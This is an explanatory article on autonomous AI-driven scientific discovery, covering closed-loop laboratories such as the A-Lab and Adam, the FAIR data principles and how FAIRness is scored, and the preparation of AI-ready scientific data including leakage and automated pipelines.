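# Autonomous AI-driven scientific discovery: linking data, models and supercomputers in closed loops

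## What a closed loop of discovery is, and where the idea came from

Autonomous scientific discovery is research in which software proposes an idea, has a computer or laboratory test it, reads the result and decides what to do next, with little or no human action between rounds. Researchers call this cycle a closed loop because each result automatically informs the choice of the next computation or experiment. The idea predates the current wave of AI, and a robot had run such cycles on yeast by 2009. The ambition to run them widely, using shared datasets, reusable AI models and supercomputers, is more recent.

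### One round of a loop

The solid electrolyte in a sodium battery must conduct sodium ions quickly, and it must be possible to make in pure form in a furnace. One family of candidates, the NASICONs (sodium superionic conductors), has a crystal framework that can hold many different metals in varying proportions, so there are far more possible compositions than anyone could try. Rendy, Fei and colleagues (2026, *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information*) searched this family with a program connected to the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California.

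In their round with tin, zirconium, indium and titanium, the program scored possible recipes with models of stability and conductivity and chose one in which tin was the most abundant of the four metals. Robots made the powder, and an X-ray instrument, which identifies crystals by how they scatter the beam, gave it a purity score of about 0.53, where 1.0 means the wanted crystal with negligible impurities. The program then cut the tin from 0.7 to 0.2 parts, raised the zirconium and indium, and sent the new recipe to the robots. That sample scored about 0.81, but its recipe lay well outside the region where the conductivity model predicts good performance. The program had improved purity while reducing the predicted conductivity, which a battery needs.

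The arithmetic behind the change of recipe is simple. The program looks for the recipe with the lowest total cost, a weighted sum of five penalties:

total cost = w₁ × instability + w₂ × lattice distortion + w₃ × distance from the good-conductor region + w₄ × impurity + w₅ × lattice mismatch

The first three penalties come from earlier knowledge and stay fixed. The last two come from the X-ray result. For example, if an impurity contains germanium, the impurity penalty applies to any new recipe with more germanium than the one that failed. The mismatch penalty favours recipes that should produce crystals with the same dimensions as the NASICON that did form in the impure sample, since the furnace can evidently make crystals of that size. The two penalties can conflict. In one test, the team started from a deliberately awkward recipe of equal parts hafnium, zirconium and germanium. Only about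 53% of the product by weight was NASICON, and the impurities contained both zirconium and germanium. The program cut the germanium from 0.67 to 0.11 but raised the zirconium, because the crystal dimensions favoured it. The second sample was a single pure phase.

Over the main campaign the A-Lab made 78 samples. NASICON was the main product in 23 of them, and the team counts 18 of those as promising, meaning that their recipes fall in or near the region predicted to conduct well. Rendy and colleagues measured the conductivity of six samples. Of the three from in or near that region, two conducted well and one hardly at all. These measurements did not feed back into the cost function. The loop used feedback on purity and included conductivity only as a prediction.

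### The parts

The example has six parts that recur in almost every system of this kind: data, a model, computing, a laboratory, a decision rule and a check.

The campaign started with 524 recipes that other laboratories had shown to work, 484 published pairs of recipe and conductivity, and 3,881 computed compositions, and then added its own results. People train models on such data. The conductivity model is a surrogate model, a fast stand-in for a slow simulation or a costly experiment. Running a trained model on new cases is called inference, and it usually takes far less computing than training. Foundation models, such as the language models behind today's chatbots, are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

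Computing speed matters because a closed loop has to wait for the results of its calculations. High-performance computing (HPC) means supercomputers and large clusters, which many users normally share through a queue. Waiting in that queue can leave a robot idle. Even a single slow calculation can be a problem. Rendy and colleagues dropped the electrostatic energy of the crystal from their stability model because, for some recipes, it took too much computation to allow rapid design.

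The laboratory makes and measures the sample. The decision rule uses everything known so far to choose the next step; here it consists of the cost function and the search for its minimum. The check distinguishes a real result from an apparent one. In the A-Lab campaign, the team counted a sample as a failure if its crystal dimensions differed too much from those predicted for the intended recipe, even if it looked pure, because the robot had then probably made a different NASICON.

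An error in one part of the loop carries over into the next. Of 16 recipes that the program redesigned after a first attempt, three gave a less pure product and two failed to give the target phase. According to Rendy and colleagues, the likely cause is that several compositions share the same crystal dimensions when many metals are involved, so the program can infer the wrong composition from a correct measurement and use it to plan the next experiment.

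### Tools, pipelines and loops

Descriptions of "AI for science" often fail to distinguish between a tool that helps a scientist, an automated pipeline and a closed loop. Asking who or what chooses the next step after each result helps to tell them apart.

When AI is used as a tool, a scientist decides what to do with its output. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents Google's Co-Scientist, which generates hypotheses and research proposals for scientists to take up or ignore.

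A pipeline follows steps that someone fixed beforehand, so nobody chooses the next step along the way. High-throughput experimentation often works like this. Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues (2023) note in *What is missing in autonomous discovery* that such experiments are often designed in full by human experts or set at the start of a campaign, however fast machines then carry them out. The computational "funnel" common in materials research is also fixed in advance. It passes a long list of candidates through a series of filters, and the filters stay the same even if a candidate that passed them all later fails in the furnace.

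A closed loop uses the result of each experiment, including a failure, to choose the next one. Maffettone and colleagues define a self-driving laboratory as a system that uses automation and AI to operate and to "select each successive experiment, without requiring human intervention". Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, likewise distinguish the field from the automation of isolated tasks by its iterative feedback. The step from pipeline to loop can be small. Software that recommends a synthesis recipe once is not a closed loop, but Sheng, Torrisi and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing like a chemist*, turned that kind of recommendation into one by photographing each thin film across many wavelengths and having an optimisation program use the results to set the next conditions. They used this loop to make Rb₃BiI₆, a compound that nobody had reported before.

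A loop can be closed even if a technician carries plates between machines, and a room full of robots is not a closed loop if they are only working through a fixed list. Real systems also combine closed-loop decisions with choices made by people. The A-Lab program redesigned 16 recipes, but the team chose which 16 to retry on practical grounds. It left out scandium because of its price and worked in multiples of eight because a furnace holds eight samples. Researchers grade such mixed systems by level of autonomy.

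An important difference between closed loops is whether their feedback comes from physical experiments or from computer models. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes agents that run physical experiments from those that test their designs against a simulator or a surrogate model. MOFA, a system for finding porous materials that capture carbon dioxide, uses simulations. *Agentic Discovery* (Pauloski, Chard and Foster, 2025) describes how an AI model generates molecular building blocks, software assembles them into candidate materials, simulations test the candidates' stability and then their gas uptake, and the results are periodically used to retrain the AI model. MOFA can identify thousands of stable candidates an hour, but it learns how the simulation behaves, and chemists still have to make the materials. Loops that learn only from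 physical measurements are less common. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) calls one such search, for battery electrolytes, "a rare example".

### From the robot scientist to the 2022 proposal

The first well-documented loop in a real laboratory was in biology. In 2004 Ross King's group described the concept of a "robot scientist", a machine that forms hypotheses, devises experiments, runs them, interprets the results and repeats the cycle. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reported a working one, called Adam. Adam studied "orphan" enzymes in baker's yeast, meaning enzymes whose reactions biologists believed took place in the cell, although nobody knew which gene was responsible.

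Adam's software held a logical model of yeast metabolism with about 1,200 genes and 800 small molecules. For each orphan enzyme, it searched databases for genes that might encode it, then used the model to predict how yeast without each gene would grow when given particular nutrients. Robots grew the altered strain and a normal one, and the software compared their growth curves. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and the experiments supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. Because growth is only indirect evidence, the researchers purified the proteins encoded by three of the genes and confirmed in manual tests that all three did what the software had predicted.

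King and colleagues accepted that the new knowledge was "of a modest kind", called the hardware and software brittle, and advised keeping a technician nearby. People had also supplied the metabolic model and the list of possible actions. When the team searched the literature, they found that strong evidence already existed for six of the 20 hypotheses. Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans because its database was incomplete, so part of the campaign had gone into questions that biologists had already answered. The team reasonably used the six as a control, since the robot had found known answers without being given them.

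The FAIR principles address that kind of failure. In *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*, Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016) asked that research data be Findable, Accessible, Interoperable and Reusable. Earlier initiatives had focused mostly on human readers, but FAIR emphasized software that must find and use data by itself, including unfamiliar types of data. Wilkinson and colleagues also intended the principles to cover algorithms, tools and workflows.

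AI models were an obvious next case, and in June 2022 researchers from Europe and the United States met at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory near Chicago, to discuss it. Their report, *FAIR for AI* by Huerta, Blaiszik and colleagues (2022), found research communities building methods and tools from scratch to meet their own needs. A group centred on Argonne proposed a common framework that November. Ravi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2022), in *FAIR principles for AI models with a practical application*, set out to join data, models and supercomputers for what they called "autonomous AI-driven discovery". Their approach rests on three pillars:

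1. Researchers create and share datasets that are FAIR and AI-ready, which roughly means fit for a model to learn from.
2. They combine those datasets with modern computing environments, so as to streamline and automate the creation and publication of AI models that are themselves FAIR.
3. They join datasets and models to data infrastructure and advanced computers that run inference quickly and automatically, with measures of how reliable the predictions are.

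In a post about the paper *The FAIR principles for AI models*, the team compared the principles to the rules of chess, the models to the pieces, and the computing and data infrastructure to the board.

Nobody had yet run a closed loop on the framework. The demonstration was a pipeline that ran models on an Argonne supercomputer to locate peaks in X-ray diffraction images, and no prediction decided which measurement came next. Ravi and colleagues called the framework a step towards autonomous discovery. Of the six parts of a loop, its pillars cover data, models, computing and some of the checking, but not a robotic laboratory or a rule for choosing experiments. The proposal added a way for many groups to share the parts, whereas Adam's makers had built nearly everything for one robot and one problem. Governments have since taken up the combination of data, models and computing on a larger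 scale, as in the United States' Genesis Mission.

### What language-model agents added

An agent is an AI system that plans steps and carries them out with software tools or instruments. Computer scientists have used the word for decades, as Pauloski and colleagues recount, but their agents were hard to design and scale. From 2023, most new agents were built around a large language model, which could read a manual or a paper and write code without a programmer preparing each case.

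*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called Coscientist, which is unrelated to Google's system of the same name. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4 four commands: search the web, run Python code, look up documentation, and carry out an experiment. Asked to perform two standard carbon-coupling reactions, Coscientist looked up the conditions, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for a liquid-handling robot. The program contained a wrong command name, which Coscientist corrected after consulting the robot's documentation. It then ran the program, and chemical analysis found the target product of both reactions. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions. The chemistry was textbook material, but the approach was new because nobody had to build a special model of the task, as King's group had for yeast.

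Other systems also took on writing and reviewing papers. According to *AI4Research* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), The AI Scientist generates an idea, runs the experiments, writes the paper and then reviews it. Pauloski and colleagues argue that the time now goes into reading the literature, setting goals and arranging syntheses. MOFA can screen materials far faster than people can do this work, so speeding it up could help more than speeding up the simulation again.

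It is harder to establish whether agents choose experiments well. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) let agents built on GPT-5 direct a search for lithium conductors. They report that the success rate rose fourfold, from one of the first 75 samples the agents proposed to four of the last 75. This is encouraging, but with so few successes, much of the rise could be luck. In explaining their choices, the agents often attributed differences in conductivity to how metal atoms arrange themselves in the crystal, but the laboratory had no instrument that could check this. A loop can evidently keep running, and even improve, on explanations that nobody has tested. What does each link, from the dataset to the final check, need before the loop can run and before anyone has good reason to believe its results?

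## FAIR data: what a machine needs in order to find and reuse a dataset

A closed loop that starts from other people's data depends on how well those people described the data. A researcher who cannot make sense of a file can email its author, but a program can usually use only the information supplied with the file.

Wilkinson and colleagues listed four things a program must do with an unfamiliar dataset: identify what kind of object it is, determine whether it is useful for the task, check whether the licence or other conditions allow its use, and act accordingly. They called data "machine-actionable" to the degree that a program can do this unaided, and expected that programs would rarely complete all four steps. A program might identify a dataset but be unable to read its format, or read it but find no licence.

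The four FAIR principles divide into fifteen short statements with codes such as F1 and R1.3. The X-ray diffraction dataset that Ravi and colleagues published from Argonne in 2022 shows what they mean in practice. It covers 69,347 diffraction peaks from a gold crystal. These peaks are the bright spots that scattered X-rays leave on a detector. Each peak has its own 11-by-11-pixel image, and the team trained its peak-finding models on these images.

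### From the identifier to the licence

The program first needs a reference to the data that will not break. Principle F1 in GO FAIR US's *FAIR Principles* specifies a "globally unique and eternally persistent identifier". The usual choice is a DOI, a code that redirects to the data's current address, so a repository can move its files without breaking links. Argonne's training and validation sets each have one. The data also need rich metadata (F2) that include the data's identifier (F3), and an entry in a searchable index (F4). F3 matters because metadata are often stored separately from the files, and a program that finds a description without an identifier cannot use it to locate the data.

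Next, the program has to obtain the files. A1 requires that it can retrieve them using their identifier, through a standard protocol that is open and free for anyone to implement, which on the web is usually HTTPS. Under A2, the metadata should remain available after the data are gone, so that a program following an old reference still finds a record of what existed.

FAIR data need not be open. Principle A1.2 allows for a login and a check on who may have access. Wilkinson and colleagues gave the example of sensitive personal data, where a public description with clear rules on how to apply for access can be highly FAIR while the data stay closed. *FAIR Ecosystems for Science at Scale* (Wilkinson and Widener, 2025; a different Wilkinson) remarks that "even seasoned FAIR practitioners can forget" that FAIR does not require openness. Argonne's own checklist puts the licence and the openness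 of the datasets under "accessible", although the principles treat licensing as part of reuse. If a closed loop uses restricted data, somebody must arrange the program's credentials before the run starts.

Once it has the files, the program must interpret them. Argonne used HDF5, an open format for large arrays of numbers. The interoperability principles cover the description of the data as well as the format. The description should use a formal, shared language (I1) and vocabularies that are themselves FAIR (I2), and state how the data relate to other data (I3). A shared vocabulary can make clear whether "temperature" refers to the furnace or the sample. The program also needs units. A model trained on the Argonne images gives the position of a peak in pixels, and the program can convert this to a physical distance only if it has the pixel width, which is 200 micrometres.

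The program also needs information about how it may use the data and how well they suit its purpose. Data should have a clear licence (R1.1) and detailed provenance (R1.2), and follow the standards of the relevant field (R1.3). Argonne's licence, CC-BY 4.0, lets anyone reuse the data if they credit the source. The team recorded in machine-readable form how it produced the data, and added notebooks, which combine explanation with runnable code, to show how to explore the images and train a model on them.

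### What a checksum catches

The Argonne team also packaged each dataset as a "BDBag", which lists every file with its checksum, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one digit in the file will almost certainly change the checksum. The recipient recalculates each checksum and compares it with the one listed. This catches incomplete downloads, files corrupted by a damaged disk and files replaced with another version, which could otherwise go unnoticed in an unsupervised loop.

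A matching checksum shows only that the file has not changed since its publisher made the list of checksums. If the detector was badly calibrated, every copy will contain the same error. A checksum also does not protect against someone who replaces both the file and the list, unless the recipient has the original checksum from elsewhere.

The Argonne data illustrate another problem that a checksum cannot detect. Ravi and colleagues describe splitting the data into a training set and a validation set, but elsewhere they describe the 13,799 validation samples as "taken from the training dataset". If that is literally true, the team measured the models' accuracy on images used to train them, and the reported accuracy may be too high.

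### Measuring FAIRness

Scoring a dataset against the FAIR principles requires turning them into tests first, because they are not a technical standard. The Research Data Alliance, an international body, did this by defining 41 indicators, which it ranks as essential, important or useful. In *Assessing the use of HL7 FHIR for implementing the FAIR guiding principles*, two specialists independently marked an emergency-department dataset pass or fail on each indicator.

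Automated tools are quicker. The best known, F-UJI, tests, for example, whether an identifier follows a recognised scheme and leads to a web page (*FAIRness and data quality assessment of urban air quality monitoring datasets*). Other requirements are harder to test automatically. *An automated solution for measuring the progress toward FAIR research data*, which introduced F-UJI, gives "rich metadata" as an example of a term that depends on tacit knowledge. Whoever writes the test has to decide how much metadata counts as rich.

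Different tools can give the same dataset very different FAIR scores. Chen and Pai (2026), in *AgentFAIR*, ran five tools on 50 geographical datasets from ten repositories and converted the results to a scale of 0 to 100. The standard deviation between tools for the same dataset averaged 15 points. One dataset about Crater Lake scored about 55 with one tool and 100 with another. Some tools read a repository's programming interface while others load the web page as a browser would, and only some give credit for partial compliance. Ten of the 50 datasets, mostly in the large and established repositories Harvard Dataverse and Figshare, scored 11.5 points or less with F-UJI. Chen and Pai attribute these low scores to failed lookups.

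A dataset can also score low because its website blocks automated tools. *The Dataset Friction Framework* (Pidduck and Modigliani, 2026) reports that F-UJI gave a German weather dataset 42% because the server misidentified the tool as a web scraper and refused its requests. A person could download the data without trouble, so the paper treats the score as a measurement error. The score does misrepresent the dataset's quality, but a research agent might be refused in the same way and be unable to access the data.

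A high FAIR score does not guarantee easy access. ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, scored 92%, yet a new user must register, obtain an access token and wait in a queue. Pidduck and Modigliani distinguish obstacles that a provider has chosen, such as registration to manage demand, from defects such as broken documentation, but a FAIR score does not separate the two.

### How FAIR published data are

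*How did data sharing evolve in the decade since the FAIR Principles?* (Samuel and Mietchen, 2026), the largest recent study, covers nearly 6.9 million open-access biomedical articles. The share with a data availability statement rose from about 2% in 2011 to 68% in 2025. Only 10.5% of the 2025 articles named a repository in that statement, while 19.3% offered the data on request. Such offers are of little use to a program and often of little use to people. In two earlier studies that the paper cites, authors honoured under 40% of requests in one and under 20% in the other.

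Samuel and Mietchen also report that their score for the quality of data sharing fell from 4.55 out of 10 in 2011 to 3.73 in 2025. The scoring method probably explains part of that fall. An article that contains a catalogue number from a gene or protein database earns six points if it has no data statement, but only one if it has a statement offering data on request. The authors acknowledge that their software probably counted some gene names as catalogue numbers. The scarcity of named repositories in 2025 is stronger evidence than the fall in the score.

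Chen and Pai then ran F-UJI on datasets that the articles linked to, in repositories they considered well equipped. The F-UJI scores appear below beside those from their own tool, which uses language models to judge each FAIR principle.

| Principle | Geographical datasets (Chen and Pai) | Datasets linked over HTTPS from biomedical articles (Samuel and Mietchen) |
|---|---|---|
| Findable | 79.7 | 32.5 |
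| Accessible | 70.4 | 37.2 |
| Interoperable | 45.3 | 20.4 |
| Reusable | 72.0 | 28.3 |

The tools and samples differ too much to compare the scores directly, and failed lookups may have lowered the F-UJI figures. But interoperability scores lowest in both assessments. Chen and Pai attribute part of their low figure to the test, which looks for vocabularies in general registries that omit many of the standard geographical ones. They also found that datasets rarely state how they relate to other data, which is information a program needs to combine sources.

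*Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (Chen, Alrashed and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests whether agents still need structured metadata now that language models can read ordinary web pages. The study compared two agents built on the same model, using 58 queries. One searched the open web, and the other searched 90 million dataset records that publishers had labelled in a standard vocabulary. The agent with the records was 65.7% more precise in returning FAIR datasets. The open-web agent answered 40% more queries, but a fifth of its results were articles and other prose pages, which are of little use to an agent that has to load a file and continue working. The comparison somewhat favours structured records, because the scoring rewarded pages with good metadata and the judge was the same language model that ran both agents.

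### Software and workflows

Wilkinson and colleagues wrote the fifteen statements with data in mind. According to Huerta and colleagues, it became clear over time that software, workflows and other digital objects needed their own interpretation of these principles. Unlike a dataset, which can sit unchanged for years, software has to run, and it depends on other software and particular hardware. Researchers have therefore written separate FAIR principles for research software and for computational workflows, the chains of steps that take data to a result.

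A workflow can have an identifier, a licence and a full description and still fail on a new machine. *Designing FAIR Workflows at OLCF* (Wilkinson, Widener and colleagues, 2025) notes that leading supercomputers are designed to last about five years, and that the same workflow is almost certain to fail on the successor. The paper recommends describing and sharing a workflow's components separately, because they break less often and other groups rarely need exactly the same workflow. Its design keeps the components in repositories and searchable records of what exists and where in registries. Workflow files can be shared safely only if they contain no passwords or access keys.

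### A FAIR dataset can still mislead

None of the fifteen statements requires the measurements to be correct. A collection of synthesis recipes could satisfy them all and still leave out every failed attempt. Good provenance may help someone discover the omission, but only if they look for it.

Correct data can also produce wrong results. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which their AI system estimated future climate change by subtracting a reconstruction of past weather from a climate model's projection. Both datasets were correct and FAIR, but the subtraction was invalid because the difference also included the model's bias. If a model runs one degree too warm and projects two degrees of warming, this method gives three degrees. Researchers usually subtract the same model's simulation of the past instead, so that most of the bias cancels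 out. The software raised no error, and the mistake was found only in review.

The FAIR principles were never meant to certify data quality, so it would be unreasonable to fault them for not doing so. Wilkinson and colleagues called good data management "a pre-condition supporting knowledge discovery and innovation", and Huerta and colleagues wrote that FAIR "is not the goal *per se*". The danger is that people will use a FAIR score as a substitute for checking the data, which is tempting when a program must choose among thousands of datasets.

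Kuznetsov and colleagues propose that datasets also carry machine-readable labels stating what kind of data they contain and which comparisons are valid, along with executable instructions for handling them. Better descriptions may not be enough. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues that they recount, an agent analysing river basins failed to weight each grid cell by its share of land, even though it had the information to do so. When the experimenters restricted the same language models to validated tools, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from about 5% to 82%. There were only seven tasks, but the result suggests that some knowledge has to be built into the tools as well as the metadata. Preparing data for a model to learn from is a separate task.

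### Who pays, and who gets the credit

A European Commission analysis cited by Chen and Pai estimated that non-FAIR data cost the EU's research economy €10.2 billion a year through duplicated work and failed reuse. The savings from better data go largely to people who reuse the data rather than to those who publish it, although the publishers do the work. That work can be substantial. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that making one climate archive searchable in plain language required expanding 1,768 descriptions of its variables, experiments and models. Opening data can also mean giving up licence income. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces ERA5, had earned €123 million from licences over eleven years before it made its data free to use.

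About 80% of researchers have now heard of FAIR, according to a speaker in *A decade of open data*, so lack of awareness is no longer the main obstacle. Digital Science's *Value over volume* argues that most researchers lack the time, and often the specialist knowledge, to produce metadata that machines can use. The company's annual survey, *The State of Open Data 2025*, reports a persistent "credit gap" and falling support for mandates.

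Mandates have had little visible effect so far. Samuel and Mietchen found no clear improvement after any major funder introduced one, although their before-and-after comparison cannot separate a policy's effect from the general decline in their score. Wilkinson and Widener suggest giving computational scientists who share reusable components a reward they value, either more supercomputer time or a better place in the queue. They warn that colleagues may resent this if they think it leaves them less supercomputer time.

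Citation is the easier reward to give, and a program could provide it automatically by recording every dataset it uses. In a 2024 survey of 581 people who used the weather centre's open data, 39% said they did not comply with the licence's requirement to credit the source.

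## AI-ready data: from raw measurements to something a model can learn from

A program that has found a dataset, downloaded it and checked its licence may still be unable to train a model on it. Two climate simulations can both follow the FAIR principles while one gives temperature on a grid of 192 by 288 points and the other on a grid of 128 by 256. A model built for one grid cannot take data on the other as input, so somebody has to convert the data first. Other datasets have gaps, mixed units or no labels. People call data AI-ready once someone has dealt with such problems, but they disagree about how much work the term covers.

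### Four definitions

Ravi and colleagues at Argonne use the least demanding definition of AI-ready data. They count a FAIR dataset as AI-ready when its publisher shares it in a format, such as HDF5, that common AI software can load. Their images of X-ray peaks easily meet this definition. A file with a tenth of its measurements missing could also meet it, because the definition covers the format and description of the data but not the measured values.

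In *Automated Data Readiness for Scientific AI*, Wilkinson, Anantharaj and colleagues (2026) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee consider FAIR necessary but insufficient. (Sean Wilkinson of Oak Ridge is not the Wilkinson of the FAIR principles.) The team requires that the data also be cleaned and validated in a way that suits the field. Feature engineering, which means calculating the quantities the model will use from the raw measurements, must be done too, and the metadata must be good enough for others to repeat the training and evaluation. The team points out that the reverse problem also occurs, when researchers have successfully trained a model on their data but lack the metadata that anyone else would need.

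Bridge2AI, a US programme for biomedical data, has seven criteria: FAIRness, provenance, characterisation, explainability before any model exists, ethics, sustainability and computability. Only computability closely resembles the Argonne definition. The emphasis on ethics and provenance suits health records, since even a well-formatted file is unusable if the patients never agreed to its use. *An actionable framework for AI-ready data* (Majithia, Carey-Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compares these criteria with seven other frameworks. It finds the Bridge2AI advice practical but too focused on the people and institutions around a dataset, at the expense of the data.

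Majithia and colleagues, who work at or with the Open Data Institute in London, have their own framework for data publishers, which covers the dataset, its metadata and the infrastructure that delivers it. The dataset should use terms consistently, so that a country is not "USA" in one row and "United States" in another. The metadata should include summary statistics and known gaps, and state which records are synthetic. The infrastructure should let programs request part of the data and should keep old versions. The team tried the framework on Re-LAION-2B, a collection of images and captions from the web. The collection met the requirements for standards and consistency but failed on anonymisation, because its makers had not explicitly dealt with faces and licence plates. An earlier version had been good enough to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. A dataset can therefore be useful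 for training, and ready in Argonne's sense, without meeting the Open Data Institute's criteria.

### Ready for what?

Much of the disagreement over whether data are ready disappears once someone specifies what the data will be used for. *Data Readiness Levels* (Lawrence, 2017) included intended use in an early grading scheme. Data in band C may be little more than a rumour that a department keeps certain records, and they leave the band when an analyst can legally load them into software. In band B, the analyst checks whether the records contain what people believe they contain. Band A describes readiness for a particular question, so data cannot reach it until someone has stated the question. In Lawrence's example, a company's customer records may be ready for predicting who will leave but not for predicting who will accept a special offer.

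Whether scientific data are ready for AI depends on the model that will use them. Many chemical databases describe a molecule with a line of text that records which atoms are bonded to which. A language model can learn from that text, but many models that predict molecular properties need the positions of the atoms in space. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciHorizon-DataEVA* that even a complete and error-free database of such text is effectively incompatible with those models.

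Data must also meet different requirements depending on whether they are used to train a model, test it or supply an agent. Training requires a large volume of data in a uniform numerical form, stored in files that many processors can read at once. A test set can be much smaller, but its contents must not have influenced the model, and someone should have inspected it. Majithia and colleagues warn that poor test data lead people to overestimate a model's accuracy.

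An agent planning an experiment may need only a few values, such as the conductivity of one compound at one temperature, with the units and licence attached. Majithia and colleagues recommend a simple programming interface that can filter by date or field and return data in a common format. A large training file is a poor fit for this, particularly if someone has rescaled the values without keeping the numbers needed to convert them back. The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* tie readiness to "suitability for specific AI use cases". The Oak Ridge work focuses on training models, especially foundation models.

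### Five levels and five stages

Brewer, Widener and colleagues (2025), in *Data Readiness for Scientific AI at Scale*, interviewed scientists at Oak Ridge and compared how people prepare data in climate science, nuclear fusion, health and materials research. The details differed, but the order of work was similar. They described it as five stages:

1. **Ingest:** collect the data and put them into standard formats.
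2. **Preprocess:** align them in space and time.
3. **Transform:** rescale the values, remove personal details and add labels.
4. **Structure:** arrange the data in the form that the model expects, such as a grid or a graph.
5. **Shard:** divide the data into training, validation and test sets, and cut them into files that many processors can read in parallel.

The team then set these stages against five levels of readiness. An empty cell means that the stage does not yet apply.

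| Level | Ingest | Preprocess | Transform | Structure | Shard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw | First acquisition | | | | |
| 2. Cleaned | Validated, in standard formats | First alignment | | | |
| 3. Labelled | Richer metadata | Standard grids | First rescaling, basic labels | | |
| 4. Feature-engineered | Faster ingestion | Fully standard alignment | Final rescaling, full labels | Features extracted | |
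| 5. Fully AI-ready | Automated | Automated | Automated and audited | Automated and validated | Split and sharded |

For example, the Oak Ridge team prepared air temperatures from TaiESM1, a Taiwanese climate model, in the form used by ClimaX, a foundation model for weather and climate. The temperatures are part of CMIP6, an international collection of climate simulations. The raw files are already well organized by the standards of most sciences, with a standard name and units for every variable.

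The first substantial change is to the grid, which goes from 192 latitudes and 288 longitudes in TaiESM1 to 128 and 256 in the prepared data. Software estimates each new value from the old points around it, so a new point halfway between two old ones at 280 and 284 kelvin gets 282. The new grid has about 40% fewer points, so this step discards detail. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that regridding may be unnecessary or undesirable for high-resolution models, so data at level 5 for ClimaX could be less suitable for another model than the raw files.

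The software next normalises the data by subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. With a mean of 280 and a standard deviation of 20, a temperature of 300 becomes 1. Temperatures in kelvin are in the hundreds while humidity may be a few thousandths, and without normalisation a model can give too much weight to a variable merely because its numbers are large. Labelling takes little work here, because the correct answer to a forecast is the weather at a later time, which the simulation already contains. The software then arranges the values by latitude, longitude and time, splits them by period and writes the files.

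Data from fusion experiments need more preparation. At DIII-D, a fusion research reactor in California, scientists extract the sensor readings for each pulse of plasma, cut them into windows of equal length, and calculate how fast quantities such as the plasma current are changing. The readings can be sparse and noisy, labels are few, and access is sometimes restricted.

The table is a useful checklist for this work, but its levels and stages overlap heavily, since each level adds one more stage. Level 5 also requires automation, which is a property of the process rather than the data, so a dataset prepared perfectly by hand would fall short of it. But readings from a badly calibrated sensor could pass through every stage. Brewer and colleagues call the scheme conceptual and leave data quality and bias largely for others to address.

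### How a test value leaks into the training data

The table puts normalisation before the split into training and test sets. Following that order literally may cause data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training.

Suppose a dataset has three training values, 2, 4 and 6, and one test value, 20. The mean of all four is 8. Subtracting it turns the training values into −6, −4 and −2, which depend on a measurement that should be hidden from the model. If the test value had been 8, the mean would have been 5 and they would have been −3, −1 and 1. The correct procedure is to subtract the mean of the training values alone, which is 4. The training values then become −2, 0 and 2 whatever the test value is, and the test value of 20 becomes 16.

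Dividing by the standard deviation makes the harm easier to see. Measured against all four values, 20 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which looks unremarkable, but against the training values alone it is about 9.8 above. The second figure correctly shows that the new measurement is unlike anything in the training data. A closed loop needs that warning, because the next experiment has no result yet and cannot contribute to any mean.

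Including test data when calculating the mean leaks information, but this may do little damage in a dataset with millions of values, because one measurement hardly changes the mean. Splitting the data badly is often worse. If many simulations of the same catalyst are split at random, that catalyst will appear in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by recognising it. Weather data has the same problem, because a model trained on conditions at eleven o'clock and one o'clock can easily predict those at noon.

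Published descriptions do not always show whether a leak occurred. If the Argonne team measured its models' accuracy on training images, that was a direct leak. But Ravi and colleagues also describe setting aside 13,869 images, 6,000 for validation and 7,869 for testing. That total is so close to the 13,799 images in question that the wording may be wrong and the evaluation sound.

### Automating the stages

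Oak Ridge's Readiness Engine for Data Integration (REDI), which Wilkinson and colleagues described in July 2026, automates the five stages, with the last renamed "output". For a field it already covers, a user runs one command, and REDI applies the appropriate steps from a library of more than 25 functions. It records the state of the data before and after every step, so someone can later trace how a value changed.

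The team tested REDI on data for four existing AI models. Specialists had already written software to prepare the data for each model, so the team could check whether REDI's output matched that software's.

- **Climate:** regridded temperatures had a correlation above 0.9999 with the reference, and differed by about 0.01 kelvin on average. The team attributes this to rounding.
- **Proteins:** eleven kinds of information about protein sequences and structures agreed to within the precision of the computer's arithmetic.
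- **Materials:** the team checked 10,000 atomic structures. Energies differed by about a ten-millionth of an electronvolt per atom.
- **Fusion:** eleven measured fields from a plasma simulation matched the reference.

These are good results for software meant to replace several separate programs. They show that REDI reproduces what specialists were already doing, including any mistakes in the reference software, but they give less evidence of how useful it would be for a dataset that no specialist has prepared.

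The team also timed each stage, using part of each collection on a single computer node.

| Field | Full collection | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | 5.4 terabytes | About 70% on writing the output |
| Proteins | 4.3 terabytes | 33% preprocessing, 29% transforming, 19% writing |
| Materials | 10 terabytes | 73% on reading the input |
| Fusion | 106 terabytes | 86% on reading the input |

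Reading and writing files took most of the time in three out of four fields. Supercomputers can move large blocks of data quickly, but a common type of storage system sends every request to open or close a file through a central server. Hundreds of thousands of small files can create a backlog there even when the disks have spare capacity. The file format also affects speed. When 32 processes read the climate data at once, a format designed for parallel access delivered about three times as much data per second as the one ClimaX uses. In such cases, a laboratory would gain more by changing the format than by buying faster processors.

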